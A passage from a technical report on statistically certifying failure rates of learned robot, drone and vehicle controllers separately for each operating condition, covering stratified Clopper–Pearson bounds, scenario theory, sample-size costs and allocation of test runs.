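| 50 | 100 | 8.8% | 20% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 300 | 3.0% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.92% | 7% | 2.3% |
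| 250 | 1,000 | 0.92% | 6% | 1.8% |

More runs per task reduce p and more tasks reduce s, so extra runs can't make up for a small number of tasks. With 50 tasks, the theorem leaves a fifth of the mixture uncertified even if the system never fails in testing.

The direct count also works with a much larger γ. Suppose the robot that fails in 0.4% of deliveries everywhere is tested 1,000 times in each of 250 conditions, with p = 2% and γ = 5%. The tester flags any condition with 13 or more failures, and there is about a 94% chance that no condition is flagged. If none is flagged, the tester can certify that at most 1.9% of conditions have a failure rate above 2%. For someone who knew only that V is exactly 0.4%, the best upper bound on that share would be 20%.

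This improvement takes 250,000 deliveries. They don't count as 250,000 independent samples for bounding V, because deliveries in the same condition tend to succeed or fail together. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that a standard bound on the outcome of a single future run requires a fresh task for every run.

### Environments known only through recorded runs

An earlier method, presented by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, starts from the scenario approach. It applies to environments with a finite number of states, in which hidden parameters such as wind strength change the probabilities of moving between states. The method uses recorded runs in one environment to put an interval around each unknown probability, then calculates the controller's success rate under the worst combination of values in those intervals.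 The result is a lower limit on the success rate in that environment, again with a small chance γ of being false.

The lowest of these limits becomes the guaranteed success rate. In scenario theory, this rate is a single decision variable, and each sampled environment constrains it. The ordinary theory assumes that the constraints are known exactly, so the main new step is to allow a few of them to be wrong. The 2026 theorem builds on this result. The main practical difference is that the 2026 method lets the user set p, whereas the 2024 method gets it from the worst sampled environment.

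One experiment simulated a drone that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, using 300 environments for training and another 300 for verification, with up to a million runs in each. With 99% confidence, the drone's success rate falls below 71% in at most 2.7% of environments. In a test on 1,000 new environments, it fell below 71% in 0.3% of them. In this report's notation, p is 29% and s is 2.7%, so V is at most about 31%.

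The user can discard the worst environments to obtain a higher guaranteed success rate. Discarding five raises the bound s to 5.2%, and discarding ten raises it to 7.5%. The observed shares also rise, to 2.3% and 5.7%. Much of the increase in the bound therefore reflects drones actually falling short more often.

When nothing is discarded, the bound s depends on the number of environments and the chosen confidence levels, not on how well the controller performs. In a test with a semi-autonomous vehicle, s was 2.7% both for a controller with a guaranteed success rate of 78% and for one with a guaranteed success rate of only 0.02%. A reader therefore also needs p to judge a controller.

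The interval method's bounds become looser as the model grows, because the method has to divide its error allowance among all the unknown transition probabilities. In the 2026 comparison on the slippery bridges, the newer method gave tighter bounds from the same runs, and its advantage was larger on a bigger grid.

### A rare condition inside the bad share

Suppose a tester has certified that a delivery robot's failure rate exceeds 1% in at most 2% of conditions. If icy conditions make up 0.5% of all conditions, they can all be among that 2%, and the robot may fall on every icy delivery. The certificate limits the share of conditions with failure rates above 1%, but it doesn't identify those conditions or limit how high their failure rates can be. Identifying them takes a separate search.

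In *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) study a drone that flies on days with different weather, treating each day as a condition. With 99.99% confidence, a flight plan with at least a 90% chance of success exists on at least 90.6% of days. This setting is more favorable to the drone than those of the later results, because the drone may use a different plan each day and the planner knows that day's weather model exactly. The same analysis shows that no such plan exists on at least 5.4% of days. They note that flying may be impossible in a rare storm, and storms could easily account for some of those days. When they doubled the probability of wind in one particular direction, the certified share of days with such a plan fell to 77%, so s depends on the mixture, as V does.

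The bound also limits the failure rate in a condition whose share is larger than the bad share, but the limit depends on what the tester treated as one condition. If ice has a share of 10% and every icy day has the same failure rate, ice is too common to be part of a bad share of 2%, so its failure rate is at most 1%. If icy days differ, the bad 2% may consist entirely of icy days, and the failure rate on ice can reach (2% + 8% × 1%)/10%, or 20.8%.

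Dividing conditions more finely eventually removes the benefit of the second level. If each condition is so specific that it determines whether the delivery succeeds, every v_k is either 0 or 100%. S(p) then equals V for every p below 100%, and the two-level claim is just an averaged bound. At the other extreme, treating all weather as one condition leaves a single failure rate, V. The tester should keep fixed during repeated runs the circumstances that stay fixed for the user, and draw the others afresh each time.

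To rule out a bad condition with a share of 0.5%, the tester needs s to be below 0.5%. With the direct count and 99% confidence, this requires sampling 919 conditions, each with hundreds of runs or more, and flagging none. If the conditions are days and all icy days are alike, typically only four or five of the 919 will be icy, and the rest will add no test results on ice.

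## Certificates for each condition

A tester can find out how often a robot fails on ice by testing it on ice. Before testing, the team divides the operating conditions into fixed cells called strata. It then samples enough situations in each stratum to compute a per-condition certificate, which is an upper bound on the failure rate v_k with a stated confidence. The calculation doesn't use the share w_k, so the bound is just as strong for a rare condition as for a common one with the same number of samples and failures.

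### Testing a finished controller

The team writes down K strata and a rule that assigns each situation to one of them. It has to do this before seeing any results, because the calculation doesn't allow for boundaries that someone draws around the failures afterwards. It then draws N_k situations independently from stratum k, runs the controller and counts the failures, f_k. The upper bound u_k is the failure rate at which f_k or fewer failures would have a probability of only β/K:

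Σ (from i = 0 to f_k) C(N_k, i) u_k^i (1 − u_k)^(N_k − i) = β/K

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. It uses the same binomial sum as a pass-fail test that allows some failures, except that the tester fixes the number of runs and solves for the failure rate. Statistical software gives u_k as the 1 − β/K quantile of a beta distribution with parameters f_k + 1 and N_k − f_k. The common textbook interval based on the normal distribution is unsafe here because its upper limit is zero after a test without failures.

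Dividing β by K limits each bound's chance of being wrong to at most β/K, so the chance that at least one of the K bounds is wrong is at most β. This is true even if some strata overlap.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 deliveries in each of its four conditions, and the numbers of failures happen to match its true failure rates. With β = 5%, each stratum gets 1.25%:

| Stratum | Failures in 1,000 | Observed rate | Upper bound u_k |
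|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ground | 1 | 0.1% | 0.64% |
| Rain | 5 | 0.5% | 1.27% |
| Heavy load | 10 | 1% | 1.96% |
| Ice | 200 | 20% | 23.0% |

The third bound is 1.96% because a robot with that failure rate in heavy-load deliveries would have only a 1.25% chance of failing ten times or fewer in 1,000. Dividing β among the strata raises the bounds only slightly. If ice had been the only stratum and received the whole 5%, its bound would have been 22.2%.

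These four bounds also limit V for any mixture of the four conditions, since V ≤ Σ w_k u_k. With ice at 1% of deliveries, the limit is 1.0%. If winter raises the share of ice to 10% and lowers the share of dry ground by the same amount, the limit becomes 3.0%, and no further testing is needed. An averaged certificate from the autumn would no longer apply. For the autumn mixture alone, an averaged test is more efficient, because 16 failures in 4,000 deliveries drawn from that mixture, only about 40 of them on ice, would give an upper bound on V of about 0.6%.

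A team can also draw samples from the whole mixture and then sort them into strata, as long as it wrote the sorting rule before sampling. The number of samples in each stratum is random, but the samples within a stratum are still independent draws, so the formula applies with the observed number.

### Designing a controller from the same samples

The calculation above doesn't apply if the team used the samples to design the controller. Suppose the team chooses d design variables, such as step height, body height and speed, so that the robot is as fast as possible while passing every sampled delivery in every stratum. The scenario approach can still bound each v_k separately.

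This follows from fixing the samples from dry ground, rain and heavy loads and letting only the icy ones vary. Each fixed sample rules out certain designs. If the constraints are convex, the remaining designs form a convex set that doesn't depend on the icy samples. The team then has to find the fastest design in this set that passes N_k random icy deliveries. That is an ordinary scenario program with d variables, so Campi and Garatti's formula applies to v_k, with N_k samples and a separate bound ε_k. The result holds for any fixed samples from the other strata, so it also holds when those samples are random. The team repeats the argument for each stratum, using β/K in place of β. With three design variables, four strata, 1,000 samples in each and β = 5%, every v_k is at most 0.81% with 95% confidence. A finished controller that failed two of 1,000 runs would get the same bound.

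The argument requires the usual scenario assumptions within each stratum. Samples from different strata must also be independent of one another, and the team must choose the sample sizes in advance. Finally, at least one design must pass every sample from every stratum, which can be hard to achieve when one gait has to work on both dry ground and ice.

*Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2012) develops the theory for designs with several probabilistic limits, each with its own ε and its own samples. These limits all concern one random quantity, while strata have different distributions. The theory still applies to strata if we draw one situation from each of the K strata and treat the K situations as a single random quantity.

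They also prove that the average of v_k over all possible draws of the samples is at most d/(N_k + 1), or about 0.3% for three variables and 1,000 samples. Suppose one new icy delivery is added to the N_k already sampled. The existing design fails on the new delivery exactly when adding it would change the design, which makes it a support constraint of the enlarged problem. At most d of the N_k + 1 icy deliveries can be support constraints, and each is equally likely to be one, so the chance that the design fails on the new delivery is at most d/(N_k + 1).

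Sometimes a number smaller than d is enough. If a stratum restricts only some of the design variables, it can supply at most that many support constraints, and Schildbach and colleagues show that it then needs fewer samples. For example, if heavy loads restricted only body height, the bound for that stratum would fall from 0.81% to 0.44%. Schildbach and colleagues contrast their method with a cruder one that combines all the limits into a single constraint and applies the strictest ε to it. The cruder method is also valid, but it makes the design more cautious than necessary wherever a looser limit would be acceptable.

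Their theory also allows discarded samples, but the discards are counted separately for each limit, so a designer can't sacrifice a rare condition unnoticed. In the earlier example, a team with 2,000 samples could discard all 40 icy ones and still certify V ≤ 5.9%. With all 40 of its samples discarded, a separate certificate for ice would give no bound below 100%.

Using d for every stratum is somewhat wasteful, because a problem with d variables has at most d support constraints across all strata combined. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) keeps a separate dataset and set of support samples for each criterion. Calafiore derives a joint law for several risks that can replace the division of β in some problems. In his example, a planner sets a separate reserve for each service region, just large enough to cover every demand in that region's sample. The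 shortage probabilities in the regions are then independent.

With four strata and β = 5%, independence alone would raise each stratum's allowance only from 1.25% to 1.27%. Calafiore also points out that the example stops working if the regions share one reserve, because the largest demand in each region no longer determines the plan. A similar problem arises when a robot uses one gait for all conditions. The joint law would then depend on how the decisive samples tend to divide among the strata, which a designer rarely knows.

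For neural controllers, a team can use the procedure of Paccagnan and colleagues, which doesn't need convexity. The same argument works here because the other strata's samples, once held fixed, can be treated as part of the training procedure, and the theorem allows any procedure. The bound on v_k then depends on how many of stratum k's own samples are in the training set. If training used ten of 1,000 icy samples, the bound for ice would be about 2.4%, again with β/K = 1.25%.

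### Nine noise settings in CORE-RL

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) certifies finished controllers for buyers who can run a vendor's software but can't look inside it, such as telecom operators that buy control software for their networks. The paper tests four controllers on each of three simulated tasks, trained with four different reinforcement learning algorithms. An episode counts as a failure if the controller doesn't complete the task or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget of 100, so failures include more than safety violations.

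One result shows the reason for combining safety violations with task failures. In a task that puts a speed limit on a simulated walking robot, one controller exceeded the safety budget in 99.8% of ordinary episodes. When its observations were slightly noisy, it never exceeded the budget, but it failed the task 93.6% of the time. Someone who counted only safety violations would conclude that the noise had made the controller perfectly safe.

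GS and colleagues test robustness by adding random noise to the controller's observations, its actions, or both. Each type of noise has three intensities (0, 0.05 and 0.10, scaled to each variable's range), which gives nine settings, each treated as a stratum. They run 10,000 episodes per setting, divide β = 10% by nine, and certify a setting if its Clopper–Pearson bound is at most 5%.

In a task called SafetyPointGoal, a simulated robot has to reach a goal while limiting its safety cost. The best controller came from TRPO-Lagrangian, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with an added penalty for safety costs. Its observed failure rates under Gaussian noise were as follows, with the upper bounds in brackets:

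| | No observation noise | Observation noise 0.05 | Observation noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action noise | 2.87% (3.28%) | 38.89% (40.01%) | 67.39% (68.46%) |
| Action noise 0.05 | 3.10% (3.52%) | 39.65% (40.78%) | 67.28% (68.35%) |
| Action noise 0.10 | 2.96% (3.37%) | 39.55% (40.68%) | 68.15% (69.21%) |

The controller passes in the three settings without observation noise and fails badly in the other six. Action noise makes almost no difference. The other three controllers fail even without noise, at rates between 7.75% and 12.28%.

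GS and colleagues don't say how often each setting would occur in use. Purely as an illustration, suppose that 98% of episodes have no noise and 2% have noise of 0.10 on both observations and actions. Then

V = 0.98 × 2.87% + 0.02 × 68.15% ≈ 4.2%,

which is under the 5% threshold. A single test of 10,000 episodes from this mixture would typically give an upper bound of about 4.4% with 90% confidence, so the controller would pass. It would continue to pass on average until the noisy setting made up more than about 3% of episodes. Most of the failures in the noisy setting are missed goals, however. The controller exceeds its safety budget in 15.09% of noisy episodes, compared with 2.09% without noise, so V would be about 2.4% if only safety violations counted.

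One of the paper's own summary tables hides failed settings by averaging. For each task and type of noise, it compares the mean of the nine settings' upper bounds with the threshold. For the walking robot under noise that an adversary chooses within fixed limits, the mean is 3.2%, so the table records a pass at 5%. The detailed results show that two of the nine settings failed, with bounds of 5.1% and 6.9%.

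Each certificate applies to one controller, not to the algorithm that trained it. GS and colleagues trained one controller per algorithm and task, from a single random seed, so the results don't show how a second TRPO-Lagrangian controller would perform. The 90% confidence covers only the nine settings for one controller and one type of noise, so a buyer who tests four controllers and keeps whichever one passes should divide β by 36. The results also depend heavily on the safety budget. Under adversarial noise, the TRPO-Lagrangian controller passes SafetyPointGoal in all nine settings with a budget of 100, but reducing the budget to 25 raises the mean of its bounds from 3.3% to 47.5%.

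### Dealing with a failed stratum

A stratum can fail certification because the controller is bad there or because the test was too short to show that it is good. In another of the simulated tasks, a TRPO-Lagrangian controller drives a car. Without noise, it failed in 4.60% of episodes, which gave a bound of 5.10%, so it failed certification. With slight action noise, it failed in 4.44% of episodes and passed with a bound of 4.93%. The noise probably didn't improve its driving. Its true failure rate may well be slightly below 5% in both settings, and a longer test could show whether it is.

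GS and colleagues suggest adding samples step by step while certification still looks feasible. A tester who plans several looks at the data has to divide β among them. At a failure rate of 68%, further testing is pointless and the team has to change something.

One option is to redesign the controller, which Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) make part of training in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They work with a cart that balances a pole and with a quadcopter, and define a safe operating region as a set of starting states. They train a neural controller and then test it from random starting states in the region, aiming to show with 99% confidence that it breaks a safety constraint or misses its performance target in at most 1% of cases. If it fails any test, they add the failed cases to the training set, retrain, and restart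 the verification from scratch.

The retrained controller has to be verified from scratch because it is a new controller and was retrained on the cases that its predecessor failed. If the delivery robot gets a new gait because of ice, its certificates for dry ground, rain and heavy loads also lapse. Repeated attempts also give bad controllers more chances to pass by luck. If each verification has a 1% chance of passing a bad controller, the chance that at least one of twenty bad controllers passes is about 18%. A team that expects several rounds should therefore divide β among them too.

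If redesign doesn't work, the team can exclude the stratum from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it declares the system fit for use. Curcio and colleagues do this automatically. They start with a small region and enlarge it in one direction at a time. If they can't find a controller that passes in the enlarged region, they return to the last verified controller and region and stop enlarging in that direction. The final regions are 6.14 times as large as the initial ones for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadcopter. If these figures compare volumes, both regions became about 57% longer in each dimension on average, since the cart has four state variables and the quadcopter has twelve.

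Excluding ice from the certificate doesn't improve the robot's performance on ice, so it helps only if someone can recognise ice beforehand and keep the robot indoors. The conditions in the certificate must also match those in use. Curcio and colleagues flew two quadcopter controllers, verified only in the small initial region, around a course in a more detailed simulator. Neither completed the course, either because it took them outside the region or because the physics differed.

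The remaining option is to let the robot detect the condition during a delivery and fall back on something safer, such as stopping and calling for help. Suppose a sensor recognises ice in 95% of icy deliveries and stopping is always safe. If the deliveries it misses are typical icy ones, the failure rate on ice drops from 20% to 1%. But they may all involve thin, transparent ice on which the robot always falls, and then the rate is 5%. Separate tests of the sensor and the gait can't distinguish these cases, so the team has to test the robot with its sensor and fallback together on fresh icy deliveries.

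### Variation inside a stratum

A certificate for ice still bounds an average over icy deliveries, which differ in temperature, slope, load and other ways. The bound for the whole mixture therefore also applies within each stratum, so a sub-condition that makes up a share q of stratum k can have a failure rate as high as min(1, u_k/q). With a 1% limit on ice, the robot could still fall on every steep icy driveway if such driveways make up no more than 1% of icy deliveries. If 1% of all deliveries are icy, this affects at most one delivery in 10,000, whereas V ≤ 1% would allow the robot to fail every time in a condition that makes up one delivery in 100.

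The simulated car is a mild example. When GS and colleagues randomly varied its physical properties between episodes, at a level of 0.25, the TRPO-Lagrangian controller failed in 4.31% of episodes and passed with a bound of 4.82%. When they fixed both mass and friction at 75% of their normal values, it failed in 5.25% of episodes, with a bound of 5.78%. The difference is small, and the second test doesn't prove that the true failure rate exceeds 5%. Still, a buyer whose cars are all light and run on slippery ground would have no certificate for that combination, even though the controller passed the test with random variation.

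For the quadcopter, the average is over starting states drawn uniformly from the region. If the enlarged region has 224 times the volume of the initial one, the initial region makes up only 0.45% of it. The controller could therefore fail from every starting state in the initial region and still meet a 1% limit for the enlarged region. This is unlikely because those states lie closest to a steady hover, but only a separate test in the initial region can rule it out. Curcio and colleagues report no violations in either region.

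A team that suspects such differences can split the stratum, for example into steep and level ice, but each part then needs its own samples and its own portion of β. Testing at single points doesn't avoid the problem, because it leaves other values uncertified. Noise intensity barely varies within each of the nine noise settings in *CORE-RL*, but they give no certificate for an intensity of 0.02. To cover the whole range from 0 to 0.05, a tester would have to draw intensities at random from it, and the result would again be an average.

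## What certificates for each condition cost in samples

Testing each condition separately takes more runs than testing the average, and how many more depends largely on whether the tester can choose the condition. The run counts below assume tests with no failures, a 1% limit on the failure rate, and 95% confidence that all the stated bounds are true. They also assume ten conditions, the rarest of which is ice, with a share of 1%.

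| Claim | Where the situations come from | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| V ≤ 1% | The mixture | 299 |
| v_k ≤ 1% in each of ten strata | The tester sets the condition | 10 × 528 = 5,280 |
| v_k ≤ 1% in each of ten strata | The mixture | about 52,800 on average |
| V ≤ 0.01% | The mixture | 29,956 |

Ten strata need ten separate tests because a delivery on dry ground provides no evidence about ice. Each test also has to be 1.77 times as long as the averaged one, because each stratum gets only a tenth of β.

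The total of 5,280 assumes that the tester can choose to test an icy delivery. If deliveries are drawn from the mixture instead, one in a hundred is icy, so collecting 528 icy ones takes 52,800 deliveries on average. For a 95% chance of collecting enough, a team needs about 56,600. In a simulator, the extra draws add little computation, because the team can draw the weather first and skip the run if it already has enough runs in that weather.

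The tighter average in the last row limits the failure rate to 1% in every region with a share of at least 1%, whether or not the region is listed, because v_k can't exceed ε/w_k. It takes fewer draws than the third row because a single claim can use all of β, while ice gets only 0.5%. The team can remove most of this difference by splitting β unevenly, but it has to fix the split before testing. If ice gets 4.1% and the other nine strata get 0.1% each, ice needs 318 runs, or 31,800 draws on average. The other strata need 688 runs each, which they will typically have after 31,800 draws if their shares are above about 2.2%.

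A cleverer analysis of the same runs can't save much. Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, prove that with fewer than

ln(1/2δ)/(2ν)

independent samples, no method can distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails at rate ν while keeping both kinds of error below δ. A system that never fails always has a clean record, and the other has one with probability (1 − ν)^N, so until that probability is small the records may look identical. For ν = 1% and δ = 5% the minimum is 116 samples. A test that must always pass a perfect system needs the full 299.

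The theorem holds for any distribution, so it applies both to icy deliveries alone and to the whole mixture. In the mixture, a 1% failure rate on ice adds only 0.01% to V, and the minimum sample size rises to 11,513. Birbil and Chi suggest avoiding this by either steering the sampling towards failures or exploiting the system's structure. They take the second approach for systems in which a linear forecast feeds a linear program. A formula gives the violation rate near a single decision in these systems, but such formulas are rarely available for neural controllers.

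### Crossed factors

The number of conditions multiplies when a team combines several factors. Five weather types, four loads and six terrains make 120 conditions, and each one needs 775 failure-free runs.

| Strata K | Runs in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 528 | 5,280 |
| 120 | 775 | 93,000 |
| 360 | 884 | 318,240 |

The last row adds three times of day. Each stratum needs roughly (ln K + ln(1/β))/ε runs, so doubling K adds about 69 runs per stratum. The total number of runs therefore grows slightly faster than K.

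These totals are feasible in simulation, where GS and colleagues ran about three million episodes for their noise tests. They are much harder to reach on hardware. Each run of a robot arm took about a minute, including rearranging the scene, in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* by Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026). At that speed, 5,280 runs take 88 hours and 93,000 take 65 days without a break.

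Tests of real robots are usually far smaller, typically with fewer than 15 trials per task according to Liao and colleagues. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials show only that the success rate is at least 83.2%, using a two-sided 95% interval. If a team ran 20 clean trials in each of ten strata, the joint 95% limit on each failure rate would be about 23%. *Physical AI* also notes that trials with the same setup or operator may be correlated, in which case they provide less information than the same number of independent trials.

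A team can avoid most of the extra runs that crossing requires by certifying each weather, load and terrain separately instead of every combination. This gives 15 overlapping strata that need 568 runs each. Every run counts towards one weather, one load and one terrain, so 568 runs on each of the six terrains, or 3,408 in all, are enough if the team varies weather and load evenly. But each combination then gets only about 28 runs. A robot that failed 10% of the time in one combination and never elsewhere would still have about a 5% chance of completing every run without a failure.

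The plan that needs fewer samples is reasonable if factors don't interact badly. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues, changing the camera position and the table height together reduced the robot's score by roughly the sum of the separate reductions. This is some evidence for additivity, but it comes from one robot model on three tabletop tasks, and the experiments measured partial progress, not rare failures.

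### The chance that a good controller passes

As the number of conditions grows, a good controller quickly becomes more likely to fail at least one test that allows no failures. Suppose a controller has a true failure rate of 0.1% in every condition, a tenth of the limit. It has a 74% chance of passing the averaged 299-run test and a 59% chance of passing a single 528-run test, but only a 0.5% chance of passing all ten of the 528-run tests. To have a 90% chance of passing all ten, it would need a failure rate of about 0.002%, or one failure in 50,000 runs.

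The remedy is a longer test that permits some failures:

| Failures allowed per stratum | Runs in each of ten strata | Total runs | Chance that the 0.1% controller passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 528 | 5,280 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1,256 | 12,560 | 91% |

The longer test has the same 95% joint confidence and takes 2.4 times as many runs. It is also the fairer one to compare with an averaged test. This controller has a 92% chance of passing the averaged test that allows one failure in 473 runs, so at a similar chance of passing, ten certificates take about 27 times as many runs as one average, rather than 18 times. For the 120 cells, allowing eight failures in about 2,240 runs per cell gives this controller a 94% chance of passing everywhere, but takes about 269,000 runs in total.

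GS and colleagues calculate similar trade-offs for a single stratum with a 5% limit and 90% confidence. The test needs at least 45 runs if none fails, 132 if three fail and 1,202 if fifty fail. A longer test can therefore pass with a higher observed failure rate, from zero at 45 runs to 4.2% at 1,202.

This controller's V is 0.1%, so the claim V ≤ 0.01% is false and a longer test would not help certify it. Certifying a tighter bound on the average takes fewer draws than certifying ten conditions separately from the same mixture, but it requires a much better controller, because the average counts evenly spread failures as heavily as concentrated ones.

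### Waiting for rare conditions on the road

Driving is the clearest case where samples come from the mixture of operating conditions. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so rare, and depend on so many variables, that most driving data contain very little information about them. Safer vehicles worsen the shortage because they produce fewer such events. In driving perception data, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing training data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

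*WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, gives an idea of how much driving it takes to sample rare conditions. An automated search for rare and difficult situations kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving it searched. Human reviewers accepted 30% of those miles, leaving 0.03% of the original driving. If each mile counts as one draw, collecting 528 accepted miles takes 1.76 million miles of driving on average. The accepted miles include very different situations, such as debris on the road and pedestrians. Collecting 528 miles of a type that made up a tenth of them would take an average of 17.6 million miles of driving.

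Liu and Feng called it impractical to drive the hundreds of millions of miles needed to evaluate overall safety. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's fleet has since driven more than 220 million miles through March 2026, but individual strata still have little data. Waymo (2026) estimates that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles its vehicles drove in Atlanta. If crashes are independent, a driver as safe as that benchmark has a 30% chance of no such crashes over the same distance, so even a record with none couldn't show with 95% confidence that the vehicles are safer on this measure. That would take about 13.5 million miles without such a crash in one city with Atlanta's benchmark crash rate, or about 24 million in each of ten such cities for 95% joint confidence.

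### Dividing a fixed number of runs

A team with a fixed budget has to decide how many runs each stratum gets, and the best division depends on what it wants to learn. Take the delivery robot with four conditions and a budget of 4,000 runs:

| | In proportion to share | Neyman allocation | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry ground | 3,200 | 2,290 | 1,000 |
| Rain | 560 | 895 | 1,000 |
| Heavy load | 200 | 450 | 1,000 |
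| Ice | 40 | 365 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of V | 0.095 points | 0.070 points | 0.088 points |
| Standard error of v on ice | 6.3 points | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |

Neyman allocation (1934) gives the most precise estimate of V by dividing the runs among strata in proportion to w_k times the standard deviation of the outcome within the stratum, which is √(v_k(1 − v_k)) for pass-fail runs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) relates this rule to proportional allocation, which minimises a worst-case error that ignores the differences in variability that Neyman's rule uses. When runs differ in cost, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) also divides each stratum's share by the square root of its cost per run, so a condition that is expensive to test gets fewer runs.

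Neyman's rule gives ice nine times its proportional number of runs only because the robot fails there so often. If the failure rate were the same in every condition, the rule would give ice its proportional 40 runs, and 40 runs without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 10% on its failure rate at 95% joint confidence. The team also doesn't know the failure rates beforehand. *TS-Neyman* (2026) estimates the variability during testing and adjusts the allocation, but it is also designed to estimate the overall mean precisely. If the first few runs on ice happened to succeed, ice could seem to need little testing.

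Certifying each condition separately requires a different division of runs. The number of runs a stratum needs depends on the limit, β and the number of permitted failures, not on its share or price. If all strata have the same limit and nobody knows where the controller is weak, they should get equal numbers of runs.

Testing each stratum equally also makes it easier to find a fault in a rare condition. Suppose the robot fails in 1% of icy deliveries and never elsewhere, and the team has 5,280 runs for ten strata. The team has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one failure if it splits the runs equally, but only a 41% chance if it samples from the mixture. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that when only one of K strata contains a fault, equal numbers do better if that stratum's share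 of the mixture is well below 1/K, and sampling from the mixture does better if the share is well above 1/K. For example, a condition with a 40% share would get 528 runs under the equal split and about 2,112 from the mixture.

Zhao and colleagues judge a test by the average failure probability that remains after repairs. Repairing a fault that almost never occurs barely lowers that average, and they warn that deliberately difficult tests may find mostly such faults. If the fault occurs mainly on ice, a customer whose deliveries are all icy would value the repair much more.

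### Saving runs by assuming more

The simplest way to reduce the number of samples is to accept a looser limit in rare strata. With a 5% limit on ice and the same share of β, ice needs 104 runs instead of 528, which reduces the average wait from 52,800 draws to 10,400. However, someone has to decide that customers on ice can bear five times the risk. Loosening also stops being useful if every limit rises in proportion to rarity, with ε_k = ε/w_k, because the certificates then guarantee no more about each condition than the averaged bound already did.

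Monotonicity can save more runs. If stronger wind never makes the robot safer, a certificate for the strongest wind also covers all weaker ones. If the five weathers are five wind strengths, testing only the strongest leaves 24 cells, which need 615 runs each, or 14,760 instead of 93,000. If heavier loads are also never safer, six cells remain and 2,862 runs are enough. Both assumptions must hold in every combination of conditions, and the one about load could easily fail in strong wind, since a gust may push over an unloaded robot more easily than a loaded one.

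Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* to simplify models of a braking car and of water tanks. Where a model allows several possible next states, they drop the ones they assume to be safer. This makes the analysis about ten times faster, and its safety estimates are provably cautious if the assumption holds. The assumption doesn't always hold, because a car slightly closer to an obstacle may detect it better, but the estimates stayed cautious in their experiments. In the tanks, very low and very high water levels are both dangerous, so a tester would have to examine both extremes.

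Learned controllers can reverse the expected order of difficulty. With noisy observations, the walking robot tested by GS and colleagues stopped exceeding its safety budget but usually failed its task, so whether the strongest noise is the worst case depends on whether task failure counts as a violation. The arm tested by Liao and colleagues performed much worse at the lowest table height than at the highest, although it had equally many training demonstrations at both. A team should therefore also test some intermediate settings. A few runs there can expose a gross error in the assumed order, but they can't confirm a 1% limit.

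Sharing information between similar strata can also reduce the number of runs needed. If all ten strata had the same failure rate, 299 runs in total would cover them all. *SureMap* (2024), a paper on measuring a model's errors separately for each group, notes that such a pooled estimate is biased unless the groups really are equal. It can still do well in small samples because it varies less. Other methods move each group's estimate only part of the way towards the overall average. Suppose 10 of 50 icy deliveries fail, and a model gives equal weight to that 20% and to the overall rate of 0.4%. Its estimate for ice is 10.2%, about half the rate observed on ice.

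Large educational surveys have the same problem with small groups of students. In simulations where subgroups differed substantially between states, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that a model with global pooling pulled its estimates too far towards the overall mean. The model's 95% intervals contained the true value much less often than those of a method that borrows mainly from similar groups. This supports selective sharing, though it still requires knowing which strata resemble ice.

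Recent work on robots uses similarity to choose the next test. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) predict a robot's performance on one task from its results on others, using the wording of the task descriptions to estimate which tasks are alike. Liao and colleagues vary object position, table height and camera position. They first ran all 2,331 feasible configurations of three tasks as a reference, then simulated budgets of 100 trials. After 30 random trials, they used a statistical model to pick the most informative configuration for each later trial. This usually matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials.

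These savings apply to estimates, not certificates. Liao and colleagues ran each configuration once and assumed that repeated runs would give nearly the same result. Certifying a 1% limit in each of the 804 configurations of one task would take 964 runs without a violation per configuration. That is about 775,000 runs, or nearly 18 months at one minute per run. A model like theirs is more useful for finding suspicious conditions, which the team can then test with fresh runs.

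### Sampling more of the failures

Importance sampling draws risky situations more often than they occur and corrects for this with weights. Suppose a team draws half of its test deliveries from ice alone and half from the ordinary mixture. About 50.5% of the deliveries are then icy, compared with 1% in the mixture, so each failure on ice counts as 0.01/0.505, or about a fiftieth of a failure. Other deliveries are half as common as in the mixture, so each of their failures counts double. The weighted failure rate still equals V on average, and it is more precise if most failures happen on ice.

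In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) turn such an estimate into a certificate. They learn where a simulated system tends to fail, then draw a fraction α of the samples from that region and the rest from the original distribution. No sample's weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), so they can prove a bound on V with confidence 1 − β for any number of samples.

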